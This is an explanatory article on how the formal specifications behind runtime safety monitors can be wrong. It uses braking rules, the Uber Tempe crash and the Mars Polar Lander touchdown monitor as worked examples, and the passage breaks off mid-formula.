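# When the formal safety specification behind a runtime monitor is itself wrong

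## What is a runtime monitor, and what does its specification say?

A runtime monitor is a component, usually a small program or circuit, that reads a system's signals while the system runs and checks whether a stated rule holds. When the rule fails, the monitor raises an alarm that triggers a response, such as a warning to the pilot, an emergency brake or a switch to a simpler controller. Engineers put monitors in aircraft, cars and robots, mostly where the rest of the system is too complicated to check completely in advance. The rule is the monitor's *specification*, the exact statement of what must hold, including any assumptions about the surroundings. A specification is *formal* if it is written in a language with a mathematically defined meaning.

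A monitor's verdict depends only on its rule and the signals it receives, not on what the rule's writers intended. So if the rule leaves out a hazard, or was written for a dry road and the road is wet, the monitor can work exactly as built and people can still get hurt. Such mistakes can enter at almost every step of making a monitor.

### From a signal to an alarm

In *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL*, Kenwright, Roop and colleagues (2026) use a test case in which a car regulates its distance from the car ahead. Both cars drive at 20 metres per second, 26 metres apart, until the front car makes an emergency stop.

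The first step is to choose the signals. Here the monitor needs the gap between the cars and the speed of the rear one, both read every half second. Each reading time is a *tick*, and the recorded sequence of readings is the *trace*. A monitor can check only the data it receives, and in practice a good deal of data never reaches it. Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, describes unobservable data as a frequent cause of delay and says that engineers sometimes have to change the specification so that it depends only on what they can observe. The resulting rule may cover less than the hazard analysis requires.

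Next, the numbers become statements that are either true or false. Kenwright and colleagues define a safe gap as at least six metres. This suits the logic but discards information, because gaps of 5.9 metres and ten centimetres both count as unsafe.

The specification also needs a rule for when the gap must be safe. One candidate is "the gap is always safe." A more forgiving rule allows a lapse if the gap is safe again within four ticks, or two seconds. Under that rule, a car could close to ten centimetres for a full second without a violation, because the formula sets no minimum gap during a lapse, even though the rule sounds reasonable in English.

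A program turns the rule into a monitor. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues write in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that engineers usually automate this step, partly because standardised monitor code makes it easier to establish that the monitor and the rule agree. At each tick, the monitor in the car-following test gives one of three verdicts: true, false or unknown. The verdict is often unknown because it may be too early to tell whether a rule about the next two seconds holds. When Kenwright and colleagues applied the recovery rule to a start-up window, the verdict stayed unknown until tick 7 and then became true.

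The specification language can itself change the rule being monitored. In *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schwenger (2020) wants an alarm unless a barometer delivers between 9 and 11 readings per second. The specification is written in RTLola, which guarantees that a monitor never runs out of memory. To make this guarantee, RTLola counts readings only at fixed moments, here once a second. Suppose 3 readings arrive in the first half of one second and 7 in the second half, then 7 and 3 in the two halves of the next second. Both counts are 10, so no alarm sounds, even though 14 readings arrived in the one-second period from the middle of the first second to the middle of the next. Schwenger acknowledges that RTLola cannot express the exact property.

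Last, someone has to connect the checker to the running system and choose the *fallback response*, the action that follows an alarm. The system can be a vehicle, but it can also be an AI agent. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, a 2026 paper, describes a monitor of this kind that can block an agent's action before it runs.

### Always, eventually, until

Most languages for such rules are forms of *temporal logic*, which adds a few words about time to ordinary true-or-false logic. "Always p", written □p, means that p holds at every step from now on. "Eventually p", or ◇p, means that p holds at some step, now or later. "p until q", or p U q, means that q holds at some step, now or later, and p holds at every step before that one. "Next p", or ○p, means that p holds one step from now.

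Linear temporal logic, the basic version, deals in steps and has no clock. Bartocci and colleagues illustrate it with a traffic light:

□((green → ○yellow) ∧ (yellow → ○red) ∧ (red → ○green))

The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". The formula means that at every step, if the light is green, it will be yellow at the next step; if it is yellow, it will be red next; and if it is red, it will be green next.

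Even this simple-looking formula can be wrong, because "next" means the next entry in the trace, whatever that is. If the monitor samples the lamp once a second, a healthy light that stays green for half a minute produces "green, green", which violates the formula immediately. The formula works only on a trace that records changes of colour and nothing else. Bartocci and colleagues give the same warning about a similar rule, which fails if someone presses the pedestrian button.

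Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced signal temporal logic, which adds clock time and comparisons between numbers. It suits physical systems, and engineers can get ready-made tools for it, such as the one in *RTAMT* (2025). A later overview by the same pair, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, contains this formula for a signal x that has to settle down after a trigger:

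□( |x| < 6 ∧ ( ↑trigger → ◇[0,600] □[0,300] ( |x| < 1 ) ) )

The brackets give windows of time, and the upward arrow marks the moment the trigger switches on. The formula says that x must always lie between −6 and 6, and that whenever the trigger switches on, x must, starting at some moment within the next 600 time units, stay between −1 and 1 for 300 time units. The car-following test uses "until" in one rule, which requires the rear car to stay above two metres per second until the gap settles between 6 and 12 metres.

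If a rule says that something must always hold, with no end date, one bad reading is enough to refute it, but a monitor can never confirm it because a later reading could still be bad. When the monitor reports no violation, that means only that the rule has not failed yet. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) contrasts monitoring with *model checking*, which examines every possible execution of a mathematical model before the system runs. A monitor examines one actual execution of the system and can do so without a model.

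### What the alarm sets off

A monitor must raise an alarm while there is still time to act. A common arrangement for this is the *Simplex architecture*, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple backup is ready to take over. The backup is often a *verified controller*, meaning that engineers have mathematically proved it meets its specification, given its assumptions. A monitor watches the system's state, and a switch gives control to the backup when the system nears the edge of a safe region.

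Simplex is one form of *runtime assurance*, the general term for mechanisms that filter a controller's commands to keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is attractive because the safety argument no longer depends on the inner workings of the complex controller, which may be a neural network or a human. The F-16 fighter has such a system to keep it from flying into the ground. The system predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre, and if that path would come within a buffer of the terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn and lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds.

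Where should the edge of the safe region lie? Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so it has broken no rule, and no controller can save it. The monitor has to act earlier, while the backup can still cope. For a car heading straight at a wall the arithmetic is short. With speed v, greatest braking a and distance d to the wall, the car can still stop as long as

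v² / 2a ≤ d

At 100 miles per hour, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the braking distance is about 125 metres. The monitor calculates where each command would put the car next. If the car would still be inside the safe region, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the backup controller applies the brakes.

This calculation depends on the assumed deceleration, a. On ice the car may manage only 2 metres per second squared, and then it needs about 500 metres to stop. A monitor that acts at 125 metres is far too late, even though its code is correct. Hobbs and colleagues make the general point that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from that model.

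Engineers still use the pattern despite these problems. The standards body ASTM has published a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the idea beyond avoiding collisions to checking whether a command still lets the vehicle complete its mission.

*Shielding* applies a related idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward which actions to take. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a component called a shield, which either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the learner's chosen action with a safe one only when the chosen action is unsafe. Software computes the shield in advance from a temporal-logic rule and a simplified model of the environment.

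*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the computation with a delivery drone that crosses a grid of cells in a southwest wind. The computation first marks the cells where the drone would hit a building. It then marks every cell from which the wind could push the drone into a marked cell whichever move the drone makes, and repeats this step until it finds no new cells. The shield forbids any move that could end in a marked cell. This strong guarantee holds for the modeled map and wind. Könighofer and colleagues write that if the model misses something that matters for safety, the shield cannot prevent the danger.

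### If the assumptions hold

The braking figure and the wind are both *environment assumptions*: conditions on the world, the sensors or the people involved that the specification takes for granted. What the system promises as long as they hold is the *guarantee*. Put together, the specification has the form

assumptions → guarantees

Designers can't do without assumptions. No controller can keep six metres behind a car that might do anything at all. But "if … then" in logic has a consequence that is easy to overlook, and Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, lay it out in four cases:

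| | Assumptions fail | Assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Guarantees fail** | specification met | specification violated |
| **Guarantees hold** | specification met | specification met |

Once an assumption in the left column fails, any behaviour meets the specification. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that must work on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 101 arrive, the system may stop serving all of them and still be correct by its specification.

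Their paper concerns *synthesis*, in which software builds a system automatically from its specification. The freedom is a practical danger there because an optimiser may use it to make a circuit smaller. A system can even cause the failure. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the owners a win provided that no player is injured, then injures one in the last few minutes.

When an assumption fails, the monitor's behaviour depends on which part of the formula the engineers gave it to check. If they gave it only the guarantee, say the six-metre gap, it still raises an alarm when the guarantee is violated, though the fallback response may no longer work. If they gave it the whole if-then formula, and the assumption was that something always holds, the verdict becomes "true" as soon as the assumption fails and stays "true" whatever happens to the gap. This is one reason to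 monitor the assumptions as well, which Goodloe, citing work by John Rushby, counts as part of any convincing safety case.

### The right rule

*Verification* checks that a system meets its specification. *Validation* checks that the specification captures what is needed for safety in the real world. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's version of the two questions, "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" A monitor does verification. It compares a trace with a rule, and it can run for years without producing evidence that the rule is good.

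Validating a specification requires evidence from outside the logic. Schwenger recommends that engineers mark where they expect alarms in a recording, run the monitor on it, and investigate any disagreements. Sometimes validation requires an experiment. The designers of the F-16 system had to decide how late an automatic pull-up should start, which they could not determine by proof. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and began to recover when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the designers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. An automatic recovery that starts later than that should not annoy an attentive pilot.

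Goodloe's example shows how much a precise rule can differ from what was intended. "Do not hit a pedestrian" is too vague for a monitor. "Maintain five meters distance from any object in the vehicle path" is more formal, but Goodloe asks whether it is what the expert wanted. In temporal logic, this rule is the short formula □(distance ≥ 5), which a program can check at every tick without error.

A monitor that sounds an alarm whenever an object in the vehicle's path is within five metres works badly on a street. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, so the alarm comes too late for a child standing in the road. In a queue at a red light, cars stop two metres apart, so the alarm sounds continuously. A drifting plastic bag also triggers it, because the bag counts as an object. A pedestrian on the kerb who is about to step out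 does not, because she is not yet in the vehicle's path. The monitor would pass verification in all these cases. The expert presumably wanted to prevent injuries, but the formula omits speed, which determines whether five metres is enough.

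## How can a specification be wrong, and how often is it?

A better rule than Goodloe's five metres would make a car brake for a stationary obstacle once the distance to it, d, falls to

v·r + v²/2b

The term v²/2b is the braking distance from the wall example, where b is now the deceleration, and v·r is the distance the car covers during the reaction time r, between the alarm and when the brakes take effect. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, v·r is 10 metres and v²/2b is 25 metres, so the threshold is 35 metres.

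This sensible rule can still be wrong in at least five ways. It may assume the wrong environment or omit a hazard. A symbol in it may not accurately represent what it names. The formula may not express what its author meant. Even if the rule is right, the fallback response may be unsafe.

### Five errors in one braking rule

A wrong assumption about the environment is the easiest error to quantify. On a wet road the brakes may slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop. The monitor still fires at 35 metres, as specified. The car travels 10 of those metres before the brakes take effect, and braking over the remaining 25 slows it only from 20 to about 14 metres per second, so it hits the obstacle at roughly 50 kilometres per hour.

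Repairing the rule by assuming a worse road can also go wrong. If the engineers set b to 2, as on ice, the threshold grows to 110 metres. A driver who brakes gently for a queue at a red light, at 3 metres per second squared, starts braking about 67 metres away. The car therefore brakes by itself well before every queue, even on dry days, until the driver gets tired of this and switches the system off, losing its protection on ice as well.

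A missing hazard is harder to spot because nothing in the rule refers to it. The braking rule covers only stationary obstacles, so the monitor raises no alarm at any distance if a van drifts into the lane and comes towards the car at 10 metres per second. Deleting the word "stationary" doesn't fix this, because the van covers 30 metres in the three seconds the car takes to stop. The alarm would have to come at 65 metres instead of 35, and even then the van would still be moving towards the stopped car. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* gives one reason why such gaps are common. Standards and industry practice often forbid requirements about what software must *not* do, so specifications tend to describe normal operation well and abnormal conditions badly.

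The values the monitor uses for the formula's symbols can also be wrong. In the formula, d is the distance to the obstacle, but the monitor gets d from a sensor, and the reading may be 0.3 seconds old. The car has moved six metres in that time, so the monitor fires at a true distance of 29 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 10 metres per second. An error in the speed v can be worse. If the car measures speed by how fast its wheels turn, and the wheels lock in a skid, v and the threshold both drop to zero, and the formula no longer requires any braking even though the car is still sliding.

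*What Went Wrong?*, in *Chapter 33. Control*, describes a real case of this kind. A site used its ordinary water supply for firefighting, and a low-pressure alarm was supposed to warn staff when they needed to bring in an alternative supply. When someone shut off the water by mistake, the pressure trapped in the pipe stayed high, so the alarm never sounded. The alarm measured pressure correctly, but its designers wanted to know whether the water supply was available.

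An engineer can also get the environment, the hazards and the sensors right and then write the wrong formula. Suppose the engineer writes

□( d ≤ v·r + v²/2b → ◇ brake )

The ◇ in this formula has no time limit, although the formula looks like "whenever the obstacle is too close, the car brakes." A car that brakes a minute after the collision satisfies it, and a monitor can never report a violation because the car may still brake later. Another engineer might take the words "falls to" literally and write d = 35 where d ≤ 35 was needed. With a reading every half second, a car at 20 metres per second may be 41 metres away, then 31, then 21. No reading equals 35, so the condition never becomes true and the rule is still satisfied when the car hits the obstacle. Such a rule is *vacuous*, meaning that a trace satisfies it only because its triggering condition never occurs.

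Finally, the response may be wrong even when the alarm is right. Suppose a lorry follows 20 metres behind the car at the same speed. The fallback response brakes the car at 8 metres per second squared, and the car stops in 25 metres, so the lorry has 45 metres in which to stop. If its driver takes a second to react and the lorry brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 60 metres, and it hits the stopped car at about 12 metres per second. If the obstacle was real, this crash may still do less harm than hitting the obstacle. If it was a radar echo from an overhead sign, the fallback response caused a crash that would not otherwise have happened.

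These kinds of error overlap. Someone could just as well call the wet road a missing hazard, since the rule doesn't mention water. Anyone counting errors by kind has to choose one category for each error, and that choice can affect the counts.

### How often are requirements to blame?

The existing error counts are for *requirements*, the statements of what a system must do, which engineers write before building it. Most of these were written in ordinary language, with precise numbers but no formal logic.

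Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined the software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Leveson gives the total as 387. Lutz classed 209 of them as safety-related, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced each of these from the fault in the program to the human mistake that led to it, and then to the flaw in the project that made the mistake likely.

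In about half of the safety-related errors, a function the software needed was present but behaved wrongly. Lutz found that the human mistake behind a fault was usually a failure to recognise or understand a requirement, although faults in the interfaces between components came mostly from poor communication between teams. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements. This proportion does not apply to all safety-related errors.

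Lutz found one class of faults that almost always involved a wrong value in a condition or limit, as in the wet-road example, where b is 8 but the road allows only 4. Of these faults, 73 per cent were safety-related, compared with 54 per cent of all the errors. However, the study covered only two spacecraft, and the engineers caught these errors before they could do any damage.

For accidents on the ground there is a review by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is a booklet about failures of industrial control systems, and its analysis of incidents has not changed since the first edition of 1995. HSE's analysts assigned each incident one primary cause, according to the phase of the system's life in which things went wrong. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a trade report, gives the result:

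| Primary cause | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The 44 per cent figure represents 15 of the 34 incidents. These were not a random sample, and even a random sample of this size would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 30 to 60 per cent. People have relied heavily on the figure anyway. FMLink concludes that about three-fifths of *all* control system failures are built in before operation begins. *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (Bowell, Cleland and Emmet, 2002) describes HSE's plans for a successor with more incidents, but the edition published a year later kept the same 34.

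Leveson makes the strongest claim, that almost all software-related aerospace accidents have involved flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do. The paper examines five losses from the late 1990s: the Ariane 5 rocket, Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander, a Milstar satellite that its launcher left in a useless orbit, and SOHO, a solar observatory that operators recovered after four months. "Almost all" is Leveson's judgement after studying many accidents, not a count, and the only numbers the paper offers in support are Lutz's.

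*Specification* (Rozier, 2016), a talk and paper about formal methods, quotes an estimate from work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory that 70 per cent of faults enter a system in the early design phases and that engineers find all but 3.5 per cent in the later stages of integration and testing. *Four Pillars for Improving the Quality of Safety-Critical Software-Reliant Systems* (Feiler, Goodenough and colleagues, 2013) gives the same 70 per cent and splits it into 35 per cent from requirements and 35 per cent from architecture design (decisions about how to build the system), so it should not be read as the share of wrong specifications. The paper cites studies published between 1981 and 2004 and gives no sample sizes.

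The newest count, in Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about nine-tenths of them in aerospace. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting every case they could document in which software behaved unexpectedly and could, in hindsight, have been written differently. They judged that extra code would have averted the problem in 22 cases (40 per cent), including those caused by missing requirements or situations nobody had anticipated. Ordinary programming mistakes accounted for ten cases, or 18 per cent (16 per cent in the paper's abstract). NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) reports the same 55 incidents, so it does not count as a second study.

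A wrong specification can fall on either side of Prokop's question about extra code, so the 40 per cent is not the share of wrong specifications. In the wet-road example, the case counts as bad data if the reviewer would repair it by changing b from 8 to 4, but as missing code if the reviewer would add a function that estimates the road's grip. Prokop also leaves root causes to later work and remarks that in all 55 cases the software arguably did exactly what its programmers had written.

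### Do these counts exaggerate?

Testing is one reason to suspect that a large share of the errors left in finished software are in its requirements. Most tests compare the code with the requirements, so they are good at finding coding errors and bad at finding wrong requirements. Suppose a project starts with 100 coding errors and 50 requirements errors. If testing removes 95 of the coding errors and 10 of the requirements errors, 40 of the 45 errors left are in the requirements. The share of errors that are in the requirements has risen from a third to 89 per cent, even though there are fewer of them than before.

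Something like this probably affects Lutz's sample, since programmers normally test the separate parts before integration and system testing. It may also affect the other studies. Feiler and colleagues, who report where errors *enter*, attribute 35 per cent to requirements, while HSE, which looked at incidents that had already happened, attributes 44 per cent to specification. The gap is in the expected direction, but the samples are so different that it may mean nothing.

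For a runtime monitor, the inflated share is arguably the more useful one, because errors that testing removed hurt nobody. If a program generates the monitor from a formula, as is usual, few coding errors should remain, so most of the remaining errors will be in the formula. The high share would then help a good deal in deciding where to look for errors, but very little in estimating how many there are.

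Selection bias is a bigger worry. HSE's booklet is meant to raise awareness, and its case studies are of preventable defects. Prokop's teams could include only incidents with credible public documentation, which favours lost spacecraft over unpublicised failures in a factory. When Bowell and colleagues planned trials of a new scheme for classifying incidents, they wanted typical events rather than large accidents, which are visible and get special handling. None of these studies has a denominator, either. A specification can be wrong for twenty years without causing an accident, and so enter no database, if the situation it gets wrong never arises.

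Investigations are also uneven. Leveson found that several official reports implicated the software but did not examine its development. It isn't obvious which way this biases the counts. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost after ground software supplied thruster data in English units where the navigation software needed metric ones. The official report recommended training the programmers to follow the interface specification, which makes the loss look like a coding error. The journalist James Oberg wrote that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had never specified the units, which would make it a missing requirement. According to the developers, the specification did call for metric units, but the conversion factor was unexplained in an equation inherited from an earlier mission, and the team did not recognise it when they changed the equation for a new thruster.

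The disagreement goes beyond one spacecraft. All five of Leveson's accidents are also in Prokop's table, but Prokop marks only two of them, Mars Polar Lander and SOHO, as cases of missing code. Prokop classifies Ariane 5 as a programming error, while Leveson blames errors of specification and design. Both descriptions are defensible, because the rocket's guidance software failed on a number too large for its format, and that software came from Ariane 4.

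Hindsight, on the other hand, can lead people to blame requirements too often, because after any accident someone can write the requirement that would have prevented it. Prokop's example is the F-22 fighter, whose computers crashed in 2007 when the aircraft crossed the international date line. Prokop thinks that requirements are rarely detailed enough in practice to cover such a case, and asks whether a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the error. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argue that engineers keep discovering requirements for complicated embedded systems, such as spacecraft, after deployment. If they are right, some of the omissions that these studies count as mistakes involved requirements that nobody had discovered yet.

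The data support little more than a rough estimate of "a third to a half of recorded cases", and those cases are not a representative sample of any wider population. That is still a large share for a type of error that testing against the requirements cannot reliably catch.

### From requirements to formulas

Few public accident reports concern a monitor generated automatically from temporal logic, and no title in Prokop's table names one. The closest entries involve conventional flight software, as on Qantas Flight 72, an airliner that pitched down in 2008 after spikes in its sensor data. The scarcity of reports is weak evidence in favour of formal monitors, because few of them have been in a position to cause an accident. Rozier's examples from aviation are an Edge 540 aircraft and NASA drones such as Swift and DragonEye.

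Most of the evidence about formal specifications comes from research on requirements errors, and whether it transfers depends on the type of error. Feiler and colleagues quote a 2003 NASA study that classified requirements errors by type. Of these errors, 33 per cent were missing requirements, 24 per cent were incorrect and 21 per cent were incomplete. Another 6 per cent were ambiguous, 5 per cent were inconsistent and 6 per cent specified too much.

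Formal logic handles the small categories of error well, because a formula has one meaning and software can search a set of formulas for contradictions. Errors in the large categories, which together make up 78 per cent, can remain after a requirement is translated into logic, a problem Rozier calls "garbage in, garbage out." For example, an engineer who faithfully translates a requirement that omits the oncoming van gets a formula that omits it too.

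Writing the formula may make the engineer ask about the van. Lutz had something like this in mind in 1993 when recommending formal specification techniques in addition to requirements in ordinary language. But the translation also introduces new errors. Braking after the crash satisfies the formula with ◇, though no reader of the English sentence "brake when the obstacle is 35 metres away" would accept it.

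## What happens when a specification leaves out a hazard?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, about 107 metres ahead, and the driving system tracked her until the impact without reporting any fault. But its rules for predicting where people would go did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

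This is the same kind of omission as the oncoming van in the braking rule, but the hazard is more common, since people cross roads in the wrong place every day. The loss of the spacecraft Mars Polar Lander is another well-documented case. The hazard left out there was a false sensor signal that some of the project's engineers had already measured. Neither project used formal logic. Uber's rules were design decisions built into software and the lander's were numbered requirements in English, but a faithful translation of either into formulas would have kept the gaps.

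### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

The second-by-second record of the crash comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle, or "other" if it was unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally got the goal of driving along that lane. "Other" objects got no goal, and the system treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also got no goal, but the system could still predict from their speed that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian. The system also discarded an object's past positions whenever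 its class changed.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
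| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road from the car's left to its right the whole time, but the system discarded her past positions whenever it changed her class. Without them it had no speed for her, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classed her as a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it used the goal assigned to that class and predicted that she would move along the road, parallel to the car. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the "stationary" object on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the system registered an emergency.

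### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or one that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency the system began *action suppression*, not braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator in the driver's seat could take over during that second, but the system did not alert her that it had begun.

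Once the second was over, the system braked up to the limits if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It never braked hard just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator began to steer with 0.02 seconds left, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. This worry was reasonable, since other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times between September 2016 and the crash, although the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed hard braking. The same worry may explain the ban on braking merely to soften a crash, which left the operator to handle such crashes.

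However, because of how the delay and the limits interacted, the permission to brake hard almost never applied to a person who stayed in the car's path. Action suppression began only when the necessary braking already exceeded a limit. If the obstacle stayed in the way, the car got closer during the one-second delay and had to brake even harder to avoid it. The system could therefore brake hard after the delay only if the situation had improved by itself, for instance because a car ahead had sped up.

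A rough calculation shows how much each rule mattered. Based on the logged speeds, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour and was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. Police tests found that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, so it needed about 21 metres to stop. By this estimate, immediate full braking would have stopped the car just in time. If the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to respond, the car would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. But if Uber had removed the delay and the ban on softening a crash while keeping its limit on how fast braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 miles per hour.

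### The operator and the factory brakes

Uber relied on the operator to do what the software could not. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to intervene when she recognised a hazard. But her phone was streaming a television show. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it and looked up about one second before the impact.

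The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It also listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. People are very bad at watching for failures in a system that rarely fails, and about five months before the crash Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. That the operator would pay attention was an environment assumption, and no device in the car checked it during the drive.

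The car, a Volvo XC90, also had a factory system that could warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists, but it was off because Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which system should take priority if both sent braking commands.

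Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Automatic braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These are best-case results, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was going about as fast as the pedestrian braking was designed to handle. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

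In the simulation, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the time of the real impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's system registered an emergency. Even a late response could have slowed the car enough for the pedestrian to walk clear, so late recognition can't fully explain her death.

The following table is a reconstruction from the NTSB's description. Neither column is Uber's own wording.

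| | Rule as it stood | Rule that was needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting a path** | Use the goal of the object's class, with no crossing goal away from a crosswalk. Discard past positions when the class changes. | Allow for a pedestrian crossing anywhere. Use all past positions, whatever the class. |
| **Braking** | In an emergency, wait one second, then brake hard only if that would avoid the collision. | In an emergency, brake hard at once, even if that would only reduce the force of the collision. |

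Uber adopted roughly what is in the right-hand column before it resumed testing in December 2018. It also let braking build up four times as fast and kept Volvo's system switched on. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the system classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. But the simulation doesn't show how much the new path rule contributed, because the newer software also classified her correctly.

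Uber reported no increase in false alarms without action suppression. But it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, so this is weak evidence about whether the original worry was justified at 45.

There is too little evidence to count a more recent robotaxi recall as another missing hazard, though it resembles one. Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers in 16 reported collisions, none of which caused injuries. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the objects or how it responded to them. It gives no more specific cause, so the rules may have covered chains while the sensors missed them.

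### A touchdown at 1,500 metres

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and NASA never heard from it again. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, traces the probable cause to a runtime monitor called the Touchdown Monitor in its engineering chapters, headed *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*.

The monitor read a magnetic sensor in each of the three landing legs 100 times a second. Two consecutive readings of contact from any one leg counted as a touchdown, and the software then shut down the descent engines. It had to do this within 50 milliseconds of a real touchdown, or the lander might tip over.

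The sensors also tended to indicate contact briefly when the legs unfolded, far above the ground. In most tests these false signals lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. With readings 10 milliseconds apart, a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two consecutive readings, and one shorter than 10 never did. In between, it depended on the timing. The board thinks that the landing then went like this:

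1. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute. At least one sensor gave two false readings in a row, and the software set that leg's touchdown variable to "true."
2. The leg stopped shaking and its sensor correctly indicated no contact. The variable stayed "true" because the program had no line to reset it.
3. About a minute later, the radar detected a height of 40 metres. The software now checked for faulty sensors, meaning any that indicated contact at that moment. The sensor that had given the false signal passed.
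4. Below 40 metres the software was allowed to act on a touchdown. The variable was "true" and the sensor had passed its check, so the software shut down the engines.

The lander would then have fallen the last 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour.

The lander's system requirements contained a clause that should have prevented this: use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface," a height the project later changed to 40 meters. When engineers turned the system requirements into software requirements, they carried over the other touchdown requirements but left out this clause. The programmers may therefore have seen no need to reset the variable, and the testers, who worked from the software requirements, never tested for it.

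A precaution against another problem made the flaw possible. Sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on earlier missions, so the requirements called for sensor readings to start before the lander entered the atmosphere. If the readings had started at 40 metres, the false signals would already have ended.

The missing clause might not have saved the lander. It didn't mention false signals, and it depended on the word "use." Above 40 metres, the software recorded a touchdown signal but did not act on it. A programmer could have read "use" as "act on" and concluded that the code complied, although the board thinks testing the clause could have exposed the error.

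A formula forces its writer to choose between the two readings. Let "contact" mean that a working sensor has just given two touchdown readings in a row, and "low" that the radar has detected 40 metres. "Once p" means that p holds now or held at some earlier step. In a reconstruction (the project wrote no such formulas), the rule that the software followed was

□( shutdown → low ∧ once contact )

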